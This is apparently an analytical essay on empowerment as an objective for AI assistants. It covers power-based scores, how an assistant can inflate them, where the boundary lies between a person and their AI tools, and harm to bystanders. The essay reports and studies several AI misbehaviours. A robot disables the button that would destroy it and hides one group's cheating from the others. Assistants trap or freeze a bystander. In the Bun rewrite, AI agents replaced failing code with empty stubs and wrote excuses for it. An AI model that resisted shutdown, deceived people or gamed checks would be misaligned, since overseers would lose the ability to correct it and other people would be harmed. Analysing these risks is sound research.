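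Cannell and a critic disagree about fun for a similar reason. Cannell thinks evolution gave people curiosity and much of their sense of fun because these drives increase empowerment. The critic argues that people enjoy things for their own sake, whatever the evolutionary reason, so an AI that valued fun only as a source of power would pursue something different from what they value. Cannell concedes that some short-term pleasures conflict with long-term options, and that an AI maximising only empowerment would keep asking people to give them up.

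The most serious disagreement is about a person who no longer wants to live. A commenter, JenniferRM, asks how the AI would respond if she decided to end her life after living fully for centuries. Cannell says that an AI concerned only with her empowerment wouldn't want her to give up, though by then she might be powerful enough that its wishes wouldn't matter. He thinks an AI serving humanity as a whole might accept some such decisions. He also argues that a well-aligned AI would prevent suicide anyway, and gives the example of a happy man made suicidal by a brain tumour, whose earlier self would have wanted someone to intervene.

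The tumour example is a reason to protect people from a treatable condition, but it is a much weaker guide to a considered decision near the end of a terminal illness. Another commenter notes that several countries permit euthanasia. JenniferRM adds that an AI maximising her empowerment would object to even the smallest reduction in it. She would consider the design a failure if she had to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she validly wanted.

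Heitzig and Potham derive a similar conflict in a toy model that uses goal-attainment power. A robot increases a person's power and can disable two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. In most versions of the model, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press the buttons too often, or unless the person would lose too much power without its help. The person can then no longer get rid of the robot permanently, even though their total score is higher.

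The researchers suggest making the robot assume there is a small chance that it will start acting randomly, or even start reducing people's power. This would give it a reason to preserve people's ability to manage without it, so they would depend on it less.

### Misleading people about one another

What people can achieve depends partly on what they expect from others. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour when accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals.

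Suppose ten fishing crews agree to limit their catch, each on the condition that all the others do too. Two crews are secretly cheating, but the fish stock can survive that. If the other eight found out, they would abandon the limit and the stock would collapse. A robot trying to preserve the crews' long-term power would have a reason to help conceal the cheating.

Heitzig and Potham propose penalising differences between what people believe about each other's behaviour and the robot's model of that behaviour. This would discourage lying and encourage the robot to share its model. But designers would have to set the size of the penalty, and the robot would still conceal the cheating if the gain from saving the stock exceeded the penalty. If the robot's model were wrong, the penalty could encourage it to spread its mistakes.

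The researchers say it is unclear whether such manipulation should count as undesirable, since the robot would use it only to increase people's total power. But the eight honest crews could no longer decide for themselves how to respond to the cheating. The score would reflect that loss only if the list of possible goals included making such decisions with accurate information.

### Defences and their limits

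Heitzig and Potham try to limit the damage from a flawed score by maximising it "softly". The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣP), where P is the long-term human power, in bits, expected from that action. A low βᵣ makes the robot less likely to choose actions that only seem empowering, but also less likely to choose those that really help.

Soft maximisation can help when the score overstates a harmful action slightly, but it offers little protection against a flaw worth hundreds of bits. If the assistant could either leave the coffee habit alone or unsettle it for 0.71 extra bits, it would unsettle it 62% of the time at βᵣ = 1 and 99% of the time at βᵣ = 10. The keystroke log adds 599 bits to the score, so the assistant would choose it over doing nothing more than 98% of the time even at βᵣ = 0.01. At that setting, it would unlock a door that gives the person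 1 extra bit only 50.2% of the time.

A separate estimator, trained on different data and kept out of the assistant's reward, can reveal some errors. In the example with 100 equally good states, the assistant's estimate for its chosen state averages 1.5 bits, but an independent estimate of that state would average the true value of 1 bit. The check works less well once the assistant trains against it. If the assistant scored each state by the lower of the two estimates and chose the state with the highest score, that score would still overstate empowerment by about 0.3 bits. Two estimators trained on similar data may also share errors. If both counted the keystroke log as an outcome, comparing them would not expose the problem, because 600 bits would be the correct value under that definition.

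Designers can exclude the log by restricting the outcome variable to things that matter, such as whether the program runs. But someone has to decide what matters, and an assistant will readily give up the person's control over anything left out. Counting only what the person perceives avoids the need for a list, but an assistant could then raise the score by providing a dashboard full of sliders that change only the display.

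Designers could also choose a reference policy, a way of behaving that people already trust, and subtract λ points from the score for every bit by which the assistant's behaviour diverges from it. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference's probability for each action by 2 raised to (score/λ), then rescales. If the reference would start a keystroke log once in a million times, λ would have to exceed about 30 to keep the probability of logging below one half. At λ = 30, an action that really gave the person 1 extra bit would become only 2.3% more likely relative to one that added nothing to the score.

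A reference that never logs keystrokes would rule out logging. It would also rule out every helpful action it never takes, so a reference that does nothing would make the assistant useless. Comparing the person's behaviour with a record from before the assistant arrived could help detect unsettled habits. But more varied behaviour doesn't prove harm, since people also vary their choices after someone unlocks a door.

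Designers could also give the assistant some other task and require only that people's power never fall below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham mention this possibility and warn that the requirement may be impossible to satisfy. In a fire that is closing off exits, for example, every available action may leave people with fewer options than before. The assistant would have no reason to inflate the score beyond the minimum, but it could still use an inflated score to hide a loss. If the minimum were 10 bits and a log contributed 600, the assistant could take away everything else the person controls and still meet the requirement.

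## Where the human ends when people act through AI tools

An empowerment score can also rise because the analyst credits a person with what the assistant did. This mistake is easy to avoid when someone presses a light switch, but harder when an organiser asks an AI agent to arrange a conference and the agent sends 200 emails, books a hall and pays the deposit. Before computing the organiser's empowerment, an analyst has to decide which of these events were the organiser's own actions and which happened in the environment. The line between the two is the human boundary. It determines the action channel, meaning the signals that count as the person's input and the route by which those signals affect the world.

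Methods for estimating empowerment take the boundary between the human and their tools as given. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents its approach as needing only one structural assumption, that there is "a notion of actions taken by the human agent". When someone works through AI agents, it is difficult to decide which actions are the human's.

### Five places to draw the line

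The innermost candidate for the boundary is the brain's output, the nerve signals that travel to the muscles. This makes the body part of the channel, so typing and steering a cursor with the eyes count as the same kind of action. An assistant that restored the use of an injured hand would rightly raise the person's empowerment score. But no ordinary assistant can record these signals. They also cause tremors and blinks, so a camera that stored every blink would raise the score too, much as a keystroke log does.

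Keystrokes, clicks and spoken words are much easier to record. They suit a typist or a game player, because each input has its own effect, but are less suitable for a person giving orders, because two wordings of the same request count as two actions.

Drawing the line at instructions solves this by grouping all the wordings that ask for the same thing. It fits the usual view of delegation, in which the person chooses what to ask for and the agent works out how to do it. However, someone has to judge which wordings are equivalent, and the agent may respond differently to wordings judged to be the same. A list of instructions also leaves out supervision, such as watching the agent and stopping it.

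A wider boundary includes the outputs a person approves. It counts an accepted block of code as the programmer's own work, whereas Ellis and colleagues count only the decision to accept it. Including approved outputs is reasonable for a minister who goes through a speech line by line before delivering it and would have struck out a bad line. It is much less reasonable for someone who clicks "accept" out of habit. The boundary also does not cover cases where nobody approves anything, as in Lunar Lander, where the copilot replaced the player's inputs directly.

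The widest candidate boundary counts everything a delegated agent does as the person's action. Many legal systems treat employment roughly this way, holding an employer liable for harm that a driver causes at work. Anyone who competes or negotiates with the organiser also faces the organiser and the agent together. But an employer may have to pay for a crash they could not have prevented, so liability is poor evidence of control. This boundary would also be dangerous in a training objective, because an agent could raise "the person's" empowerment by acquiring more money, accounts and computers for itself, even if it never followed another instruction.

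### How much an instruction can carry

Suppose that a person's intention W affects the world only through an instruction X, which an agent turns into a result Y. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ H(X).

The first step is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. It applies here because the agent's only information about the intention comes from the instruction and the starting state, so the agent's work can't add information about what the person wanted.

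A person who can give one of 1,024 instructions has at most 10 bits of influence over the result. If those instructions lead to only 16 different results, the maximum is 4 bits. If an AI agent makes 5,000 binary choices while carrying out the instruction, it can make them in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways, so its empowerment could be as high as 5,000 bits. But if the agent carries out each instruction in a fixed way, at most 1,024 of those combinations can occur.

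With the widest boundary, the person's score would be up to 5,000 bits, even though they can't choose among 10¹⁵⁰⁵ results. Drawing the boundary at the instruction gives the right number of choices but doesn't measure how much each one decides. Ten bits can select one of 1,024 colours for a lamp or one of 1,024 designs for a hospital. If someone could once choose only the lamp's colour, and an agent now lets them choose the hospital's design instead, their score stays at 10 bits.

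With the narrow boundary, an analyst can still measure what a tool adds by choosing the outcome variable well. Suppose the outcome is which hospital design is finished by Friday. Without the agent, no design will be finished whatever the person types, so their empowerment is zero. With the agent, it is up to 10 bits. The gain appears because the analyst decided beforehand that finished designs mattered.

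The 10-bit limit also assumes that the person sends one instruction and then leaves the agent alone. Follow-up messages raise the limit, so 50 of them, each chosen from 1,024 possible messages, bring it to 510 bits. Choosing not to intervene can also convey information. If the agent pauses at each of its 5,000 choices and the person can reverse any of them, the limit is 5,000 bits, even if the person lets nearly all of them stand. But spending five seconds on each choice would take almost seven hours, so an analyst should check that the person had enough time before crediting them with all 5,000 bits.

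Timing affects the score in another way, because empowerment is measured from the present state. Someone who gives an agent a standing instruction on Monday and can't revise it has up to 10 bits of empowerment on Monday and none on Tuesday, although the agent carries out their wishes all week. Delegation concentrates the person's control in the moment they give the instruction, so an estimate that starts later will miss it.

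### One engineer and 64 agents

A large software project from 2026 shows how much the choice of boundary can matter. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. AI agents wrote the new code over 11 days in about 50 workflows. Each workflow was a loop in which one instance of the Claude model did a piece of work, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 instances ran at once, and one engineer supervised them.

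Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which develops Claude and owns Bun, so he is describing his employer's product. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a Bun version number higher than the latest regular release. This is some outside support for the claim that Anthropic had shipped the new version, but it doesn't show who decided what during the rewrite.

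Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. The agents then began to interfere with one another by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, so he had the workflow forbid such commands. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and told Claude to change the loop when he saw a problem. After the whole test suite passed, he checked that the tests were really running and merged the new code into Bun.

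Sumner doesn't discuss empowerment, and the following estimates are not his. They assume that he typed 20,000 words (about 120,000 characters) and that the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. He reports that the model produced 690 million tokens before the merge.

| What counts as Sumner's action | Calculation | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to merge | Accept or reject | 1 |
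| Instructions in ordinary English | 120,000 characters × about 1 bit | 120,000 |
| Keystrokes | 120,000 keys × 6 bits | 720,000 |
| Everything the agents wrote | 690 million tokens × 15.6 bits | 10.8 billion |

The second row is lower than the third because most letters in English are easy to predict from the ones before them. A common rough estimate is that English text carries 1 bit of information per character. The highest ceiling is about ten billion times the lowest. None of these ceilings is an estimate of his empowerment, which also depends on what the actions changed.

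If the outcome is how Bun behaves, Sumner's empowerment may have been quite small, because the translation was meant to leave that behaviour unchanged. Most of the billions of bits in the last row distinguish between ways of writing a program that should do the same thing. On this view, he mainly controlled whether the rewrite happened, which is 1 bit, the same as a lamp switch. Goal-attainment power doesn't capture the size of the achievement either. If he could already attain 1,000 goals with certainty, adding "Bun runs in Rust" would raise his score by 0.0014 bits.

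Counting approved outputs as a person's actions is difficult here because Sumner didn't have time to read everything he approved. The merge added 1,009,272 lines. If he had spent ten seconds on each line and never slept, he could have read about 95,000 of them in 11 days, or 9%. He says he read a lot of the code side by side with the original, but he also relied on the tests and on checking that the reviewing agents caught discrepancies, so to a large extent he was approving a process.

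That process produced some surprises. The agents left a temporary value of 64 in the part of the program that stores long filenames. This reduced the number of these filenames it could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. The team has since fixed this and the 18 other known regressions. With the widest boundary, choosing that value and discarding the agents' unsaved changes were both Sumner's actions. It is more accurate to treat both as events in his environment that he was responsible for dealing with.

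The narrower boundaries show more about where Sumner was in control. At one stage he asked the agents to get every code package to compile. They took this as permission to replace faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and began writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later both habits had stopped. His rule was 107 characters long, so it carried roughly 100 bits, but a sentence that every agent ignored could have carried just as many. The evidence that his rule mattered is the difference in what the agents did before and after it.

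### Does the tool belong to the person?

Philosophers have debated a similar boundary for the mind. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind if he always has it with him, can easily look up the information in it and trusts it automatically. They also considered requiring that he had consciously endorsed each entry at some point.

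By these standards, a trusted assistant that stores a person's plans might be part of the person. An assistant that anticipates what they want is a harder case, because it acts on conclusions they have never endorsed. Persuasion is a bigger problem, because if past endorsement weren't required, the case for counting an assistant as part of someone would get stronger the more readily they believed whatever it told them. An assistant that overrules its user fails the test of trust, at least for the decisions the user objects to.

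Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close causal connection between a mind and a thing doesn't make the thing part of the mind. Their objection matters even more for measuring control. Clark and Chalmers asked where Otto's beliefs are, and his notebook makes no choices, but an AI assistant could hold a person's memories and still make decisions the person would reject.

In 2020, David Krakauer and colleagues proposed a criterion that treats an individual as something that carries information from its own past into its future. They measure this with the mutual information between the individual's present and later states. One version of the measure counts only the information about the later state that the individual's present state adds to what the environment's present state already provides.

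Suppose someone holds an opinion, yes or no, that stays the same from day to day. The first version gives 1 bit, because today's opinion predicts tomorrow's. Now suppose the person repeats whatever their assistant says. If the assistant's view never changes, the first version still gives 1 bit. The second gives zero, because anyone who knows the assistant's view learns nothing more from the person's. This looks like a useful way to detect a person whose opinions come from a machine.

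The measure also gives zero when a person forms their own views and an assistant predicts them perfectly. In both cases, the person and the assistant always agree and neither ever changes, so the data are identical. Distinguishing persuasion from prediction requires an experiment, such as changing the assistant's view and checking whether the person's view changes too. Overruling a person may not affect either version of the measure, because the person can keep an opinion that no longer has any effect.

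Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, build their criterion on experiments of this kind. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. It slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right therefore finds the cheese with a probability of

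0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the experimenters make the left square the likely place for the cheese and let the mouse learn this, the mouse starts going left. They can also make the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the mouse was choosing to get the cheese, it then stops responding to where the cheese is. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

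Kenton and colleagues write that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. Their test suggests a way to tell which approvals to count as a person's actions. Suppose an assistant asks permission to delete a folder. An experimenter could change what is in the folder, tell the person, and see whether the answer changes. Someone who approves deleting old drafts but refuses when the folder holds the only copy of a thesis is making a decision. If they approve both deletions, their click adds nothing to the assistant's choice.

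The same approach works for an assistant that anticipates its user and acts without asking. The person's silence counts as a decision if they can cancel the action and would do so if its consequences were worse, but not if the assistant overrules every cancellation. Persuasion is a less clear case, because the test assumes that people know what their actions will do. Someone the assistant has deceived may adapt sensibly to consequences that aren't real.

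The test is less helpful in separating a person from a tool they use well. Kenton and colleagues don't count an ordinary thermostat as an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because the designers would have built it differently in that case. By the same reasoning, Sumner and the workflows he kept revising belong to one larger system. But Anthropic's training of the model also helped create those workflows, so the same reasoning would also include that training in the system.

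Their algorithm then groups decisions that respond to the same valued outcome and assigns each group to one agent. In a model with a single variable for whether the program works, an engineer and an assistant who both adjust to that variable for its own sake would form one agent, and so would two engineers. The algorithm can't settle whether a well-matched assistant is part of its user, because its correctness proof assumes that decisions linked in this way belong to the same agent.

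### How far the person steers the machine

An analyst can also treat the tool as separate from the person and measure how much one influences the other. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose this measure as one of three quantities for guiding a robot. They start from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. Asimov thought the same requirements applied to any good tool, which should be safe, do what its user wants and be hard to break. Salge and Polani thought robots at the time couldn't reliably interpret such laws in ordinary language.

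Salge and Polani therefore use the robot's own empowerment for self-preservation and the human's empowerment for protection. For obedience they use human-to-robot empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's later sensor readings:

E(H→R) = max over p(a_H) of I(A_H; S′_R).

Here A_H is the person's action and S′_R is what the robot later senses. A robot that raises this quantity has a reason to stay near the person and respond to what they do. The researchers don't claim that it is a full account of ethical behaviour, and they treat all three quantities as secondary to the robot's main task.

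When empowerment is measured by a person's influence on the robot's sensors, a robot can do nothing in response to spoken orders and still give the person empowerment. If its microphone perfectly registers which of 1,024 orders the person gave, the person already has 10 bits. Measuring influence on the robot's movements instead would give zero. The equivalent for a software agent is to measure influence on what the agent does after receiving a message, excluding its record of the message.

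Even then, the measure captures the user's influence, not the agent's obedience. A robot that always does the opposite of what its user says gives that user as many bits of influence as one that always complies. Selective disobedience also barely lowers the measure. If an agent follows 1,023 of its 1,024 possible orders but treats the last one, "stop", as "continue", its user's influence falls from 10 bits to log₂ 1,023, a loss of only 0.0014 bits.

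An agent lowers the score if it fetches coffee before anyone asks and the person can't send it back, because ordering coffee then changes nothing. Persuasion doesn't change the score, because the calculation assumes that the person chooses their actions freely, regardless of what they see or hear. A robot that talked its user into giving only the orders it preferred would still be scored as fully steerable.

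The person's influence as a share of everything the agent could have done is informative only if the analyst first removes the choices that make no difference to the person. In the example with 5,000 binary choices, the person's 10 bits are 0.2% of the total, but such a low share does not necessarily mean that the person has lost control. The computer in a car engine makes many small adjustments that no driver wants to make, and a driver who took them all over would have less control of the car.

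Human-to-robot empowerment nevertheless excludes the machine's abilities from the person's score. For an agent like Sumner's, a sensible starting point is to treat the person's instructions and the interventions they have time to make as input, and the agent as part of the channel. The analyst could then report two figures, one for the person's influence over the agent's behaviour and one for their influence over the results they care about. If the agent acquired more computers without becoming easier to direct, neither figure would rise.

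### Actions the assistant can't see

An assistant can only count the actions it observes. If the organiser phones the hall and changes the date, an agent that sees only its chat window will attribute the change to chance. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids this problem by training on data that include every action of the simulated human. Outside a simulator, people also act by talking to a colleague, unplugging a cable or deciding not to use the assistant.

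When the assistant's record of an action is unreliable but depends only on the action, the data-processing inequality applies again, so the estimate can't exceed the true value. If a person uses both positions of a reliable lamp switch equally often and the assistant misreads the position 10% of the time, it will estimate 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the switch also misfires 10% of the time, the record disagrees with the lamp 18% of the time, and the assistant will estimate 0.32 bits when the true value is 0.53.

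The assistant instead overestimates empowerment if it infers the action from the result. An assistant that can't see the switch might assume that the person has turned it on whenever the lamp is lit. The inferred action then always matches the lamp, and the estimate is 1 bit, even if the switch misfires half the time and the person has no control. When actions are hidden, the assistant can also credit the wrong input. An organiser might click "postpone" in an app, which does nothing, and then phone the hall to change the date. If the assistant can't see the call, it may conclude that the click changed the date.

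These errors matter more once an assistant acts on the score. If the assistant can't observe phone calls, blocking them doesn't lower the score, and moving people to a channel it records could raise it. If the organiser can choose among eight dates by phone or in the app but always phones, the assistant estimates 0 bits of influence. Blocking the phone would force the organiser to use the app and could raise the estimate to 3 bits, even though the organiser could already choose any of the eight dates and now has one fewer way to do so. Recording every phone call would correct the estimate, but many people would refuse that surveillance.

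### Findings only the assistant understands

Counting the assistant as separate from the person also lets us compare how fast each gains power. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot trained to increase human power might increase its own by more without aiming to. Their example is a robot that does research and tells people everything it finds. If people can't understand some of the findings, only the robot can use those directly.

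Suppose the person and the robot can each attain eight goals with certainty at first, giving each 3 bits of power. The research then allows the person to attain 16 goals, which raises their power to 4 bits, and the robot 256, which raises its power to 8 bits. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem, given that the person has gained power too.

The answer depends partly on whether the person can direct the robot to use what it knows. Goal-attainment power takes the robot's behaviour into account, so if the person could name any of the 256 goals and rely on the robot to pursue it, they would have 8 bits too. They would fall back to 4 if the robot stopped working or cooperating. The person also can't ask for a result they have never heard of or don't understand well enough to want.

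Heitzig and Potham's idea of having the robot account for the chance that it will fail would also discourage this kind of dependence. Teaching a person to use a finding would then be worth more than using it for them, because the person would still have what they learned if the robot failed. The size of the effect depends on the probability of failure that the designers choose.

Sumner faced a similar choice about how to translate Bun from Zig to Rust. He had the agents follow the original line by line, partly so that his team could still maintain the program. He says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust version. If so, the team can keep changing Bun without the agents. A complete redesign might have made better use of Rust, but if only the agents had understood it, the team would have needed them for every later repair.

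## Several people: users, bystanders and groups

A robot that assists a nurse shares the corridor with patients, visitors and other staff. These people are part of the nurse's environment, so the robot can raise the nurse's empowerment by changing what they can do. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, trained simulated assistants to serve one person, the user, and measured the effect on another, the bystander. The assistants often reduced the bystander's control, although nothing in their training rewarded them for doing so.

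### What each estimate assumes about everyone else

Suppose Ana and Ben are at opposite ends of a hallway, each with a switch that turns the same lamp on or off. Each has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if the other stays idle, and none if the other flips their switch at random half the time.

An analyst who assumes that everyone else stays idle would therefore estimate 1 bit of empowerment for each of them, although a lamp with two states can't give them more than 1 bit in total. If the analyst assumed instead that everyone else acts at random, both estimates would be zero, although the two people together decide whether the lamp is lit.

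Researchers have made different assumptions about how others will act. Yang and her co-authors assume random movement, while Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that other people might have. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as noise. In that paper, when two pendulums linked by a tendon had motors of very different strengths, the stronger one tended to hold itself upright and restrict the weaker one. With similar motors, both could stand upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did.

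If other people's actions are treated as noise, an assistant can raise one person's score by stopping everyone else from acting. For example, if Ben had been flipping his switch at random, disabling it would raise Ana's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit. The same effect appeared in a simulated flock of 100 agents. When all the others acted to increase one leader's empowerment, the leader's score rose, but the others gave up their own freedom of direction, lining up with one another while the leader flew the opposite way.

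### Measuring the loss to a bystander

The 2026 revision of Yang and her co-authors' paper, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, defines the harm by comparing two assistants. If J_B is the bystander's empowerment added up over a run, the loss is

D_B = J_B(with the reference assistant) − J_B(with the trained assistant),

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive. The reference assistant acts at random.

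This reference affects what counts as harm. Suppose a bystander has 1 bit of empowerment with no assistant present, 1.3 bits with a random assistant that happens to knock boxes out of the way, and 1.1 bits with the trained one. Under the definition, this counts as disempowerment, although the bystander is better off than with no assistant. If the bystander instead had 0.6 bits with the random assistant and 0.8 bits with the trained one, this would not count as disempowerment, although the bystander would have 0.2 bits less than with no assistant.

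Yang and colleagues estimate each person's empowerment by simulation:

1. Choose a first move for the person, and let everyone else, including the assistant, move at random.
2. For the next two steps, let everyone move at random, including the person, and record the square where the person ends up.
3. Repeat this many times for each possible first move, then compute the mutual information between the first move and the final square, giving every first move equal weight.

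The result is much lower than three-step empowerment because the person's own second and third moves count as noise. On an open grid with four reliable moves and no option to stand still, a person can reach 16 squares in three steps, so three-step empowerment is 4 bits, but the estimator gives 0.62 bits. Blocking an exit more than three steps away also has no effect on the estimate.

Contrary to the 2025 version, this kind of estimate isn't always a lower bound on effective empowerment, because the estimator gives a positive score even to someone who always makes the same move. This also makes the estimator better at detecting some harms, such as locking a nearby door that the bystander never uses.

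### Boxes in a hallway

The first experiments used four hand-designed grids with movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earned a separate reward for reaching a goal, and both could occupy the goal square at once, so they weren't competing for it. In one grid, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway to make room for the user. This blocked the bystander's way out, and the assistant never pulled the box back. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside.

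The bystander lost empowerment in all four grids, whether the assistant maximised estimated empowerment, the variance proxy from *AvE*, or either of two measures of reachable states from Franzmeyer and colleagues. In the last grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do this more and more often, although its only reward was the user's score. People in these grids can't walk through one another, so freezing the bystander may have helped the user by keeping the bystander from wandering into the user's path.

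Moving the keys and goals around in the hallway grid produced 110 variations, and the empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. But all 110 had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. The 2026 revision generated 100 new layouts for each combination of objective and assistant ability. The rate of disempowerment ranged from 27% to 96% across the combinations.

Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts. Assistants that worked towards the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96%, a higher rate at every level of ability. These results suggest that the larger problem is serving one person and ignoring everyone else, although the title of the 2025 paper attributes the harm to empowerment.

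The assistant's abilities also mattered, but no set of abilities was safest for both objectives. The abilities that produced the lowest rate for empowerment assistants, 27%, produced the highest for goal-directed ones, 96%. The assistants harmed the bystander by blocking their path, narrowing the space around them, leaving them trapped or freezing them.

None of these rates predicts how often a bystander would lose control in a home or a hospital. The grids were only five squares by five, and the program that generated them always started the user where boxes could trap them. It also kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander often had more to lose than to gain. The simulated people followed a fixed route-finding program. A real bystander could push the box aside or ask the robot to move it, and a real user might object to seeing someone shut in.

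### When harm is guaranteed

The revised paper includes a theorem about actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, which it calls local tradeoffs. Suppose each such action costs the bystander at least δ bits, and the trained assistant takes them η more times than the random one. If everything else it does differently gives the bystander back at most ε bits, then

D_B ≥ ηδ − ε.

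If five extra actions each take 0.2 bits from the bystander, and the bystander gets back at most 0.6 bits, the net loss is at least 0.4 bits. The main example is closing a bottleneck, which removes some of the states the bystander could have reached. If closing it also helps the user, the assistant has a reason to do so whenever it can.

The theorem shows how small harms add up, but it assumes that the assistant keeps choosing these actions. That assumption matters most, and only experiments can measure how often the assistant will choose them.

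### Adding the bystander to the objective

The 2025 paper also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this assistant significantly increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in 48%. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell compared with the ordinary assistant. Yang and her co-authors had expected the sum to protect the bystander less well. They doubt that it would suit an assistant whose main job is to help the user, and point out that with many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

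A plain sum also ignores how control is distributed. Two people with 3 bits each have the same total as one person with 5 bits and another with 1. Heitzig and Potham wanted to stop a robot from concentrating power in a few hands, so they combine individual scores differently:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is one person's goal-attainment power, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects the people with the least. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each score 2, while 5 bits and 1 bit score only 0.91.

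This formula would have discouraged the assistant from blocking the hallway. Suppose a user has 1 bit of empowerment and a bystander has 3. Freeing the user by trapping the bystander swaps their values and leaves P unchanged at 0.68. Freeing the user without trapping anyone gives both 3 bits and raises P to 2.

It also limits the effect of an inflated score. If two people each had 3 bits and a keystroke log raised one person's score to 600, a plain sum would rise by 597 bits, but P would rise only from 2 to 3, because each person's term cannot fall below zero.

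An equal split doesn't always give the highest P, however. If a full course of medicine would give either of two patients 3 bits and half a course would do nothing, giving it all to one patient gives a higher P than dividing it.

### How strongly to protect the weakest

Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people with 1 bit each can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to zero, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. The limit is one other person when ξ = 1 and seven when ξ = 3. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong protection may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, which other people's gains shouldn't outweigh.

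The objection is that an assistant following this formula can pass over large improvements for many people to give one person an improvement they might barely notice. At ξ = 2, raising one person from 1 bit to 1.1 bits counts for more than giving unlimited power to eight people who have 4 bits each.

A lower ξ reduces this problem but removes most of the protection for individuals in a large population. Suppose a million people have 3 bits each and ξ = 1. Taking all 3 bits from one of them is worthwhile if everyone else gains about a hundred-thousandth of a bit. To rule out taking all of one person's bits to benefit a million people who have 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 20. A person with 2 bits would then count about a million times as much in the sum as a person with 3. No single value of ξ protects individuals in a city and also gives sensible answers in a household, so a designer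 who wants to guarantee people a minimum of control would do better to add a separate rule for it.

The formula also treats everyone alike, so a robot bought to help at home would give the neighbours as much weight as its user. A robot that put its user first, and only had to keep total human power from falling, could still harm a neighbour if the user gained enough to offset the loss. Protecting bystanders reliably would require limiting how much power each of them could lose.

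### What a group can do together

Individual scores can miss control that people have only as a group. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote whether to adopt a proposal. If the other four vote at random, one member's vote gives them 0.10 bits of empowerment over the result, and the five scores add up to about half a bit. If all five are going to vote yes, no member can change the result alone, so each score is zero. An assistant designed to maximize only these scores could then abolish the committee and make the decision itself without lowering any of them.

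One remedy is to treat the group as a single agent. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), on training teams of cooperating programs, defines joint empowerment as the capacity of the channel from everyone's actions, chosen together, to the next state. By this definition, the committee has 1 bit however its members intend to vote, and Ana and Ben together have 1 bit with their lamp. The 2025 bystander paper attributes its joint objective to van der Heiden and colleagues, but adding up individual scores would give Ana and Ben either 2 bits or none, depending on what each is assumed to do.

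Joint empowerment doesn't show who in the group has control, because a committee whose chair decides everything also has 1 bit. The measure also assumes perfect coordination, which is reasonable for five people in a room but not for a million strangers who could in principle all stop buying a product on the same day.

Heitzig and Potham suggest another approach in a footnote, in which a group could have collective goals and its power would depend on how reliably its members could attain them together. The overall score would include the power of groups as well as individuals. If the committee could reliably adopt or reject the proposal, it would have 1 bit of power of its own, and an assistant that took over the decision would lower the score.

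Heitzig and Potham don't develop the idea further, and it would need a model of how each group behaves when it pursues a shared goal. Twenty people can form more than a million groups, so someone would also have to choose which ones to include. Some groups, such as cartels, have power largely at other people's expense. Heitzig and Potham also leave the question of how one person's actions affect another's power for later research.

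### Who is included in the sum

Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics and about who counts as human to arise when their approach is applied on a very large scale. Their formula makes these questions urgent because adding a person lowers P unless that person has unlimited power. If two people have 3 bits each, P is 2. Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers P to 1.42, even though the first two still have 3 bits each.

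An assistant could therefore raise P by reducing the number of people counted. With one person at 5 bits and another at 1, P is 0.91. If the second person dies and drops out of the sum, P rises to 5. If the dead remain in the sum with 0 bits, P falls to −0.04, so the assistant has a reason to prevent the death. Similarly, if people enter the sum only at birth, each birth lowers P, and the assistant has a reason to discourage people from having children.

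## Checking estimates against the control people actually have

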